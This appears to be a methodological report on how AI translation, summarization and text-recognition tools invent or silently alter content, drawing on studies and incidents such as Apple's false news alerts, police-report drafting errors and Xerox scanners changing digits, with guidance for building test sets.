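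Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, tested ALMA-7B-R, a smaller model built for translation, on 500,000 English news sentences. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the German translations, 0.04% of the Czech and Russian ones, 0.08% of the Icelandic ones and 0.46% of the Chinese ones. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 87% of a set of flagged German translations and 97% of a set of flagged Chinese translations. Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made failures more likely. Further training on the model's own failures, paired with better translations, cut the failure rate by 96% on average.

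Chinese had the worst results of the five languages in Tang and colleagues' study, but the fewest cases of the eleven in the Alibaba study, with 51 compared to 1,025 for Portuguese. Testers therefore can't assume that a language that is safe with one model is safe with another.

These low rates do not extend to languages with very little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested language models on translation into English from languages including Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. For conversational medical text, the whole output was often invented. Some of the invented text was religious, some was racist or violent, and some spread misinformation.

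In the two large counts, severe failures affected between one in 10,000 and one in 200 sentences in widely used languages. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Small additions are probably more common than severe failures, but there is no good estimate of their rate. Vasileva and Sim found 22 such additions in 197 English-Italian segments (11%), but these were all segments on which translators had left comments, and the translations date from 2023, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary text today.

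### How detectors work

Suppose a tool translates a German sentence meaning "There is a marvelous view from the window" as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The figures in this example are invented, but the three methods are standard.

The first method uses the probability that the decoder gave to its whole output, which is the product of the probabilities of the pieces. The score is the logarithm of that product divided by the number of pieces L, including the stop symbol:

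(1 / L) × log P(output | source)

The decoder might give "The" a probability of 5%, "staff" 10%, "were" 80% and "very" 70%. It might give "friendly", "and" and "helpful" 90% each, and the stop symbol 95%. The geometric mean is about 46% per piece. Only the first two words look suspicious, because the rest are easy to predict once the sentence has begun. A correct translation with unusual wording could easily score the same.

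The second method estimates how much each output word depends on the source and how much on the words already written. A tool called ALTI+ traces these contributions through the model's layers and averages them across the translation. The source might account for 60% of a faithful translation but only 20% of the sentence about the staff. But averaging hides small inventions. If 18 words of a translation score 60% and two invented words score 20%, the average is still 56%. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't normally give their customers.

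The third method compares meanings and needs only the two texts. A separate model such as LaBSE turns each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors in any language. The faithful translation might score 0.9 for similarity and the one about the staff 0.2. A variant called XNLI estimates the probability that each sentence implies the other and multiplies the two. In principle this is a good way to detect additions. The original doesn't imply that the missile program is "North Korea's", even though the translation with that addition implies the original.

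Dale and colleagues compared these methods on 3,415 German-English translations, 323 of which human annotators had judged to be hallucinations. They set each detector to catch 90% of the inventions and calculated what share of its alarms were correct:

| Method | Correct alarms, all inventions | Correct alarms, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's own probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 12.5% | 67.4% |
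| Similarity of meaning (LaBSE) | 25.9% | 70.3% |
| Mutual implication (XNLI) | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| Automatic quality score (COMET-QE) | 14.2% | 6.0% |

Picking translations at random would have been right 9.5% of the time, so the decoder's own probability was only a little better than chance at this setting. Even LaBSE would have flagged about 1,120 translations to find 291 inventions. The test set is harder than ordinary text because it consists of translations that earlier methods had marked as suspicious, but inventions are so rare in ordinary text that false alarms can still outnumber them.

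Detectors have improved since 2022, mainly for obvious failures. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (2024) used general language models as detectors and got the best results so far in 13 of 16 translation directions, though the average gain was only 2 points on a 100-point scale. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024) combined several detectors. *OTTAWA* (2024) matched individual words in the source and the translation, which can reveal invented or omitted content.

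Small additions remain hard to find. Vasileva and Sim report that LaBSE was inadequate for detecting them. Their own quality model found only 4 of the 22 small additions in their test set, though it raised no false alarms. A word-matching program that flagged any two neighboring words in the translation without a counterpart in the source found 17, but it also raised 59 false alarms. Many of these came from ordinary translations, such as three Italian words for the English "get". The five additions it missed were each one word long, like "breathtaking" before "view".

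Researchers also use language models to judge translations. The models used by Wu and colleagues agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of additions and nearly all other failures. This figure overstates the models' accuracy, because the test contained only cases that the models had already flagged and the linguists had confirmed. It doesn't measure how much invented content the models missed.

Better test data is now available. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 350,959 translations in 38 language pairs, with the invented passages marked by professional translators. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) provides 45,000 Sinhala-English examples made by corrupting correct translations. Artificial errors are easy to produce, but a detector that finds them may still miss the errors real tools make.

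### Incidents in asylum cases, hospitals and courts

Most documented incidents involve ordinary mistranslation rather than invented content. In asylum cases, even a small error can make an applicant's statements appear inconsistent. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto speaker whose US claim failed because the written application did not match the interviews. The Lowy Institute describes what seems to be the same case and says that an automated system had changed "I" to "we", which changed who the testimony was about.

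OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases* (2023) lists names translated as months, a familiar mistranslation. In Futurism's *Language Barrier*, an applicant called an abusive father "mi jefe", a colloquial expression that a translation app rendered literally as "boss". In Context's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, the founder of a translators' collective relays one member's estimate that machine translation caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. The estimate doesn't distinguish between kinds of error.

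Hospitals have a practical reason to use machine translation, since professional translation of written instructions commonly takes several days, according to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. The evidence on accuracy comes from tests, not from injured patients. In 2021, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* reported that Google Translate kept the meaning of 330 of 400 instructions, with rates from 55% to 94% across languages. Ibuprofen became "anti-tank missile" in Armenian, which a patient would question, but the blood thinner Coumadin became "soybean" in Chinese, which a patient could mistake for dietary advice.

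Newer tools do better in the languages tested. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese translations. A small pilot, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, reported that Claude Sonnet's Spanish translations were clinically acceptable. But *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* cites a study of 400 GPT-4o translations in which some errors were potentially harmful and accuracy varied by language.

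Two US courts have excluded evidence because of Google Translate. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, published in 2026 on the interpreters' blog rpstranslations, recounts both cases. In Kansas, Google Translate mistranslated the verb in a trooper's question, "Can I search the car?", producing Spanish closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of drugs. In 2018, a federal court ruled that the driver had not clearly consented.

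The Pennsylvania case comes closer to fabrication. The app turned a driver's spoken answer into nonsense that included "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat", and it didn't translate some of his longer answers at all. An appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence in 2021. Without the recording, nobody can tell whether the nonsense came from the speech recognition or the translation.

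The same blog describes a Palestinian worker whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The output was short and plausible, and reportedly no Arabic-speaking officer checked the original before the arrest. The mistranslation seems more likely to have come from a misread word than from free invention.

None of these incidents clearly involves a fluent passage that the tool made up. This may be because such passages are rare in common languages, but also because people seldom compare a believable translation with its source.

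### Building a test set

The tester should start with the language pairs and directions that people actually use, and test each direction separately. The numbers below are suggestions for one direction.

| Text | Number | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Segments of ordinary documents, chosen at random | 500 | Any content without support in the source |
| Headings, labels and single words, including items like "1/3" | 100 | Added detail, or a comment instead of a translation |
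| Sentences with misspellings, wrong capitals, missing endings or a stray word at the start, each beside a clean copy | 100 pairs | Output unrelated to the clean translation |
| Sentences with quotations, web addresses or words in capitals | 100 | Detached text and loops |
| Sentences that differ only in a name, dose, date or "not" | 100 pairs | A difference that disappears or changes |
| Text in the target language, in a third language or in a mixture | 50 | Invented content, or output in the wrong language |
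| Swearing, threats and instructions such as "answer this question" | 50 | A refusal, a softened version or an answer |
| Long documents | 20 | Additions and loops, especially near the end |

Only the first row can provide a rate for ordinary use, and 500 segments are too few to measure rare failures. If a tool fails once in 3,000 segments, a sample of 500 has only a 15% chance of containing a failure. Testers should therefore also run about 30,000 real segments through the tool and screen the results automatically for:

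- text in a language other than the target
- a four-word sequence that occurs at least two times more in the output than any such sequence does in the source
- the same output for different sources
- numbers, units or names without a counterpart in the source
- low similarity of meaning
- two or more neighboring words that match nothing in the source.

A language model can also check translations. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) uses a separate prompt for each kind of failure, and its prompt for untranslated text exempts brand names and other terms that a translator may deliberately keep.

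Two people who read both languages should independently review everything flagged and several hundred segments that passed, since any errors the screening missed will be among those that passed. Even professionals find this difficult. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), subtitled "Humans and Models Are Both Challenged", used data with two or three independent annotations per segment. Reviewers can follow *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, which counted misinterpretations, omissions and additions separately in translated Korean patient notes and recorded whether each error could change the diagnosis. The results should list each language direction separately, because an average can hide one in which the tool invents whole documents.

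## Checking summaries of documents, messages and meetings

Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave out most of its source, and selecting, merging and rewording material can each introduce a claim that the source doesn't contain. Testers also have no single correct summary to compare the result with. Two good summaries of the same report may have hardly any sentences in common, so a word-for-word comparison is a poor test of either.

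Shortening a text adds to the risk. Words like "may", "if" and "up to" are easy to drop because the sentence reads just as well without them.

### Common failures

| Failure | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Merged events | "Ana has resigned." "Ben's contract ends on Friday." | Ana leaves on Friday. |
| Wrong speaker | Ana: "Ben thinks the ladder is unsafe. I don't." | Ana thinks the ladder is unsafe. |
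| Proposal reported as a decision | "We could close the office on Fridays." | The office will close on Fridays. |
| Lost qualifier | In a 26-week trial, a drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. | The drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. |
| Inserted background knowledge | "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition" | Female genital circumcision |

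The first three examples are invented. The drug example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), and the abbreviation example comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of a tool that advises clinicians based on their notes. A model needs background knowledge to interpret an abbreviation, but it introduces an error when it picks the wrong meaning and states it as fact.

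### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, an iPhone feature that condenses notifications showed some BBC readers a summary in which Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported that he had. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) describes how Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to switch the feature off.

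Other false alerts followed. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* lists one that named a darts world champion hours before play and another, credited to the Washington Post, that began "Pete Hegseth fired". An alert based on New York Times headlines said that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had been arrested. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that this alert combined three articles. Willison (2024), a software developer, traces the error to a headline about an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court. Both accounts can be right, because a tool that shortens three headlines to one line may drop a word such as "warrant".

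The BBC complained in December 2024. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple responded only in January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Critics said this was not enough, and in mid-January Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that the feature came back that year. Users now had to opt in to use it for news, and a test version in July showed them a warning in red, quoted by 9to5Mac, that summarizing "may change the meaning of original headlines". *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the warning was still there in August 2026. The warning's advice to check the original takes away much of the point of a summary. Willison understood that a small model on the phone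 wrote the 2024 alerts, so they are weak evidence about larger models.

### Police reports

Several companies sell software that drafts police reports from body camera recordings. In December 2025, a sergeant in Heber City, Utah, told FOX 13 News that one draft had turned an officer into a frog (*How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*). The software had picked up sound from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) and others repeated the story.

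The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reports an earlier version of the story with different details, which the city's police chief told the council in late October. The chief had heard it from a son-in-law in the West Jordan police and thought the film was something like "Harry Potter". There may have been two incidents, or one that changed in the retelling. It is also unclear which product wrote the report.

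In both versions, the report described a film's soundtrack as part of the events. The dialogue was on the recording, so someone who only checked whether the words appeared in the transcript could have marked the claim as supported. Readers would recognize that an officer turning into a frog is an error, but a television voice saying "I've got a gun" could end up in a report and look normal.

Form One, a tool from the police equipment company Axon, struggled with names and license plates in the town of Lafayette even when the recording stated them clearly, according to a Forbes investigation quoted by Techdirt. One officer said that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) mentions an experimental tool that drafted a witness statement and added something invented. The paper argues that police should list such a draft among the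 case's unused material, even if they correct the error before anyone signs the statement.

It is hard to find out how common these errors are. Axon's other drafting tool, Draft One, does not keep its original draft. The digital rights group EFF pointed out in July 2025 that this makes it impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI wrote or how often officers correct its mistakes. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) reports that evaluations of AI tools for body camera footage have examined acceptance and time saved, not whether the output matches the evidence.

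### Social work and meetings

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, published a study of AI transcription tools in social work, many of which also write summaries. The researchers consulted 39 social workers who had used the tools, across 17 local authorities. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes a case in which a tool wrote that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The social worker caught the error. In other cases, wrong names and someone's comments about a cat stayed on a child's file because nobody had proofread the document properly.

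In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026), the institute's associate director, writes that some social workers spent a few minutes checking the output and others spent hours. Local authorities had no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias. Still, most of those interviewed were enthusiastic, and one said that AI had halved their workload. Parker thinks the tools, used responsibly, may do as well as an overstretched social worker. The study can't show whether they do, because it collected experiences and did not measure an error rate.

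Some of the social workers left the tools running in internal meetings. There seems to be no public case of a faulty meeting summary as well documented as Apple's alerts, probably because these summaries seldom leave the organization. But most of the failures in the table can occur in them, since people in meetings interrupt each other, suggest tentative ideas and change their minds. The summary also depends on the transcript's speaker labels. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* warns that using a language model to correct wrong words or labels can introduce more errors than it removes, unless the model has been trained for that task.

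### Research summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee measured one kind of lost qualifier on a large scale. They had ten language models write 4,900 summaries of scientific texts, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts and the rest on 100 full medical articles. They then compared how broadly each text stated its results. A conclusion counted as generalized if it did at least one of the following:

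- described a whole category without a number or limit, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

For the 100 medical abstracts, the table shows the share of texts with a generalized conclusion. The second request included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
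| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader for every model tested this way except Claude. Across all the abstracts, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by 90%. The researchers aren't sure why. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may treat sweeping statements as more credible than they should, which could explain why they overgeneralize but not why they do it more when asked for accuracy.

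The paper's best-known result is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, but these figures are percentage-point differences from the original abstracts. The overgeneralization rate was 20% for the abstracts, 46% for DeepSeek and 93% for LLaMA.

Another widely quoted claim is that AI summaries of the medical articles were nearly five times as likely to generalize as summaries by experts. It is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, which is not the ratio of the two percentages. If 20% of the experts' summaries generalized, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds for the AI summaries would be 4.85 times that, or 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of summaries, less than three times the experts' percentage.

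The measure also depends heavily on tense. In the published counts for the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries always equals the number that changed from past to present tense. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and the summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would feel misled by that. The sentence about the diabetes drug is more misleading because it drops the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and states that the drug is safe. A tester should count changes like these as errors, but not a change of tense like the one in the coffee summary.

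The study's newest models date from early 2025, so its advice to prefer Claude or older models is out of date. Its texts and method would still work just as well on current models.

### Summaries of patient records

Hospitals use language models to condense records that can run to hundreds of notes. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint on one such tool, Epic IP Insights, that Bodanki and colleagues posted in August 2026. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that split the summaries into single facts and checked each one. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

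Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one clinical fact in eight, but that figure is the share of facts that the detector flagged. Physicians checked the detector on only five summaries, which contained 295 facts, and disagreed with it on nine of them. If all nine were false alarms, and false alarms were as common in the other summaries, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. If all nine were instead errors that the detector missed, the true rate would be closer to 15%. The rate also depends on whether the detector searches the whole record or only the notes that the tool used.

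That second point matters because the tool used an average of just 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital records are very repetitive, so a good summary may not need most of them, but the tool can't include information from notes it never reads. The selection was also unstable. When the researchers regenerated 385 summaries, only 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the originals.

Evidence on similar tools is mixed. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot with 100 admissions in which residents edited the AI's summaries less than physicians' own, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI's. A May 2026 study by Grolleau concluded that such summaries can be used with minimal safety risk, according to the medical reference service epocrates (2026). The study relied on harms that physicians reported, so it would miss errors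 they overlooked.

A hospital group in Taiwan had a tool for nursing handovers that sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that the developers tightened the instructions and required nurses to confirm every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. They solved this part of the problem by displaying temperatures and other vital signs directly from the record and using the model to summarize only the narrative text.

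### Published rates of faithfulness

Researchers call a summary faithful if the document supports everything in it. Faithfulness rates differ widely across recent studies, partly because the studies test different tasks. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) describes a model that moves existing reports into fixed templates, which leaves little room for invention. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites an earlier test of commercial legal research tools, which answer questions from retrieved documents.

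| Task | What counts as a failure | Rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring radiology reports | A report with unsupported content | 1.0% of X-ray reports, 1.5% of CT reports | Doctors in training |
| Advising clinicians on their notes | A response with fabricated or inaccurate content | 3.4% | Human evaluators |
| Summarizing hospital records | An unsupported fact | 11.79% | Automated detector |
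| Answering legal questions | Hallucinated content | Over 17% | Researchers |

None of these rates comes from a general ranking of models, and they can't be turned into one. A low rate of invented content also doesn't rule out other errors. In the radiology study, missing content was the main error in 63 of the 100 lowest-scoring reports, and invented content was the main error in only four.

A hospital can test its own system more directly. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a language model to write new questions and answers from real, de-identified records, so the test can be updated as the records change. A buyer who sees a vendor's faithfulness score should ask for the details in the table, and for the length and type of the documents used.

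### Checking a summary claim by claim

The labeling rule for clinical notes works for any summary, but besides the facts, a reviewer should check who made each claim, how certain it was, and whether it was an idea, a plan or a decision. In this invented example, three colleagues discuss a heating system.

| Line | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Osei | "The supplier says it could cut our gas bill by up to 20%, if we insulate the roof first." |
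| 2 | Lind | "What would the roof cost?" |
| 3 | Osei | "About £40,000, and we don't have that in the budget." |
| 4 | Lind | "I'm against it, then. It broke down last winter at two of the three sites that have it." |
| 5 | Varga | "We could order in March and do the roof later." |
| 6 | Osei | "Let's get a second quote and decide on the 12th." |
| 7 | Varga | "Fine, I'll ask for one." |

The tool's summary contains six claims:

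| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The new system will cut the gas bill by 20% | Line 1: "could", "up to" and "if" | Fabricated, intrinsic |
| Insulating the roof would cost about £40,000 | Line 3 | Supported |
| Osei suggested ordering in March | Line 5: Varga did | Fabricated, intrinsic |
| The team agreed to order in March | Line 6: they postponed the decision | Fabricated, intrinsic |
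| Varga will get a second quote | Line 7 | Supported |
| The system qualifies for a government grant | None | Fabricated, extrinsic |

### When every sentence is true

Suppose the tool produces another summary: "The supplier says the new heating system could cut the gas bill by up to 20% if the roof is insulated first. Varga suggested ordering in March. Varga will get a second quote, and the team will decide on the 12th." The recording supports every claim, but a manager who reads this will think the purchase is nearly settled, because the summary omits the breakdowns, the missing £40,000 and Lind's objection.

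Checking a summary claim by claim can't reveal what it leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find what is missing from an AI-drafted legal document is to redo the work.

The sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched a network of license plate cameras for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. According to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, one officer used the AI tool Draft One for a report that covers the deputies' legal discussion in two sentences. According to those sentences, no criminal charges applied and the deputies considered a civil lawsuit against the supplier of the pill. They leave out who raised the question of charges and how seriously anyone pursued it. The sheriff's office has refused to release the footage, so outsiders can't check whether the summary is fair.

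To check a sample of summaries, a reviewer can read each source before seeing its summary and list the facts that the summary's intended reader would need. For the heating discussion, the list might be the conditional saving, the unfunded £40,000, the breakdowns, Lind's objection and the postponed decision. The second summary contains two of the five. Two reviewers should write their lists separately, because people also disagree about what is important. An omission is weaker evidence of a bad summary if only one reviewer listed the missing fact.

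As with transcripts, it also helps to run the tool several times. If three summaries out of five mention the breakdowns, the manager could miss them by reading only one.

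## Testing text recognition on scanned documents

A reviewer can easily check recognized text by comparing it with the scanned page, but this works only if the scan shows what was on the paper. Many office scanners had been changing numbers for years before the problem was discovered in 2013, and no language model was involved.

### The Xerox scanners

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel describes scanning a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre, an office scanner and copier. On the scan, one room was labeled as about 22 square meters and a much larger room next to it as only 14. In a cost table, 65 had become 85, which was noticeable only because such tables usually list amounts in ascending order. One machine made the same errors every time, while another made different ones on each run. Text recognition was switched off, so the files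 contained only images.

The scanners saved these pictures in JBIG2, an image format for black-and-white pages. Software can make JBIG2 files very small by storing similar shapes only once:

1. It cuts the page into small patches, typically one per character.
2. It groups the patches that look alike.
3. It stores one patch from each group and only the positions of the others.
4. When someone opens the file, the stored patch appears at all of those positions.

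If a small 6 ends up in a group of 8s, the page shows an 8 in its place. A safer method also stores how each patch differs from the group's shared patch, which restores the 6, but the Xerox machines apparently skipped this step.

Most compression damage blurs a character, so the reader can see that something is wrong. Here the false digit was a sharp image of a real digit from the same page, in the right font and size, so only a reader who knew roughly what numbers to expect could notice the error.

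Xerox's support staff had not heard of the problem, although the manuals mentioned possible character substitution in the "normal" compression mode. On August 7, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin assured customers that character substitution would not occur with the factory settings (Dastin's *Update on Scanning Issue* collects the statements). Kriesel reproduced the problem with those settings, and on August 11 Dastin acknowledged a software bug. The first patches followed on August 22. Xerox (2013) associated the errors with "stress documents", such as pages with small type or pages scanned several times, but Kriesel found that small characters could change even when they were perfectly readable. By his account, the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. In 2015, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

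Tests of text recognition normally use the scan as the reference. If the scanner has changed a digit, a tool that copies the scan perfectly will reproduce the error, and the test won't detect it. Testers should therefore check some scans against the paper originals and save test pages without lossy compression.

### How a vision-language model reads a page

A traditional recognizer usually finds the lines of text on a page and then reads each one separately. A VLM takes in the whole page at once, typically after shrinking it. olmOCR 2, an open text recognition system from the Allen Institute for AI, reduces the longer side of a page to 1,288 pixels (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025, *olmOCR 2*). A normal office scan of an A4 page is about 3,500 pixels high. When small type loses detail in the shrinking, the model relies more on its language prior to decide what to write.

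Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested this on DeepSeek-OCR, a model designed to represent a page with very few vectors. They rendered 112 English documents as clean images and then replaced all the words with random letters. The model's precision fell from 88% to 20% in the most compressed mode, and from 98% to 62% in the least compressed mode they tested. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system with separate stages, lost only 4.9 points and still reached 89.5%. MinerU also has separate stages, but it scored under 10% because it wrongly treated the whole page as a single block.

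No real document consists of random letters, and part of the drop may reflect unfamiliar letter sequences. In the same study's examples with ordinary text, DeepSeek-OCR silently corrected "ayreadl" to "already". It also read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected", which matches neither the page nor the intended word.

Other failures have more to do with the page than the words. The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists incomplete coverage of complex layouts and errors that build up over a long output.

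### Altered words on clean pages

Lee and colleagues at Amazon built a more realistic test called FaithC4. It has 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, made from web text. The researchers changed about 5% of the characters on each page by scrambling words ("sdanartd" for "standard"), inserting random letters or substituting similar-looking ones ("stsndord"). The correct transcription is the altered text. Every character is legible, so a tool doesn't need to guess.

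The test covered 15 systems: eight general VLMs, five VLMs specialized in text recognition, and two traditional recognizers, Tesseract and docTR. The table shows some of the results for English pages with scrambled words. The fourth column is the product of the second and third.

| System | Scrambled words read wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words restored | Errors in unaltered words, compared with the original page |
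|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| docTR | 0.80% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% → 0.68% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% | 0.35% → 2.18% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

Figures such as 58.6% can't be shares of all scrambled words, though the paper's text describes them that way, because the categories add up to 100% and none covers words read correctly. olmOCR-2-7B, the model behind olmOCR 2, silently corrected about 28 of every 1,000 scrambled words, not 586.

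Gemini-3-Flash is a general VLM, yet it restored none of the scrambled words and made about as few errors as the traditional systems. This shows that VLMs don't inevitably correct text silently. The study doesn't explain why this model differs from the others. Size alone probably isn't the reason, since the larger Qwen models weren't consistently more faithful than the smaller ones. Gemini-3-Flash was less robust in Korean, where the alterations raised its word error rate by 1.3 to 2.1 points, compared with at most 0.23 points in English.

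The scrambled words also led to errors elsewhere on the page. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%. An average English page has 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled. At these rates, and counting missing words as errors, the model gets about two of the scrambled words and 16 of the other 555 wrong, compared with two errors on the whole original page. A tester who checks only the scrambled words will therefore miss most of the errors.

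In a separate experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read one highlighted word per page. It restored the original spelling of 7.6% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones. Scrambling a short word changes the model's internal representation less, which probably makes the original easier to recover. The true rate for the longer words could still be about 2%, and the experiment tested only one small model. Models can also change long words in other ways, as DeepSeek-OCR's "expected" shows.

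An instruction to copy everything exactly, without correcting anything, removed roughly 30% to 50% of the added errors in the two models tested. It also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's word error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

The pattern holds in other scripts. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text. The character error rates of five VLMs rose by 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, while those of two traditional recognizers rose by no more than 6. Changing the word order had little effect, so the models seem to rely more on familiar spellings than on sensible sentences.

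### The Uruguayan archive

Real archives have worse pages than these. *When Low CER is Not Enough* used 175 images of documents from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985), most of them typewritten and all scanned from microfilm. Historians and human rights investigators use this archive to identify victims and reconstruct events, so a wrong name can do real harm. The researchers tested 17 systems that can run on a local computer, one of them in two modes. Five of the results show how much the ranking depends on the measure:

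| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% |
| Surya-OCR | Specialized VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% |
| docTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.18% | 10.87% | 22.42% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% |

On a typical page, Qwen 3.6 made about a seventh as many character errors as Tesseract. But its mean character error rate was more than six times its median and slightly higher than the means of docTR and PP-OCRv5. The paper's statement that VLMs consistently outperform traditional systems therefore doesn't hold for mean error rates.

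A few very bad pages can produce such a gap. If most pages had a CER of 2% and the failed ones 100%, about 16 failures among the 175 pages would raise the mean to 11%. Some of the actual failed transcriptions skipped large parts of a page, and others ended in endless repetition, often after a row of dots. Readers can notice these failures by comparing the length of the text with the page.

The other failures are harder to spot. In lists of names, VLMs added people who were not there, even though the print was clear. They also replaced one person or country with another in legible text, and the sentences still read normally. A false name barely affects the CER because it adds only a few character errors.

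The models had instructions not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read the page. Most of the models shown still filled an unreadable area with plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' language priors. Surya corrected less Spanish spelling than the other VLMs, but it often turned unclear Spanish words into English ones.

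The study gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so readers can't use it to estimate how many false names to expect per thousand pages. It also excluded commercial services because of the archive's privacy rules.

### Characters that nobody can read

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, tried to measure whether models leave out illegible characters instead of guessing them. Their benchmark, KIE-HVQA, has 400 test items with questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions that the researchers had blurred or partly covered. A model should copy the clear characters, include unclear ones that a person could still make out, and leave a space for the rest. In their example, the "t" and "i" of "Beautiful" are completely hidden, so the right answer leaves them out. Any reader could guess that word, but a similar guess at an identity number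 or a dose could be wrong.

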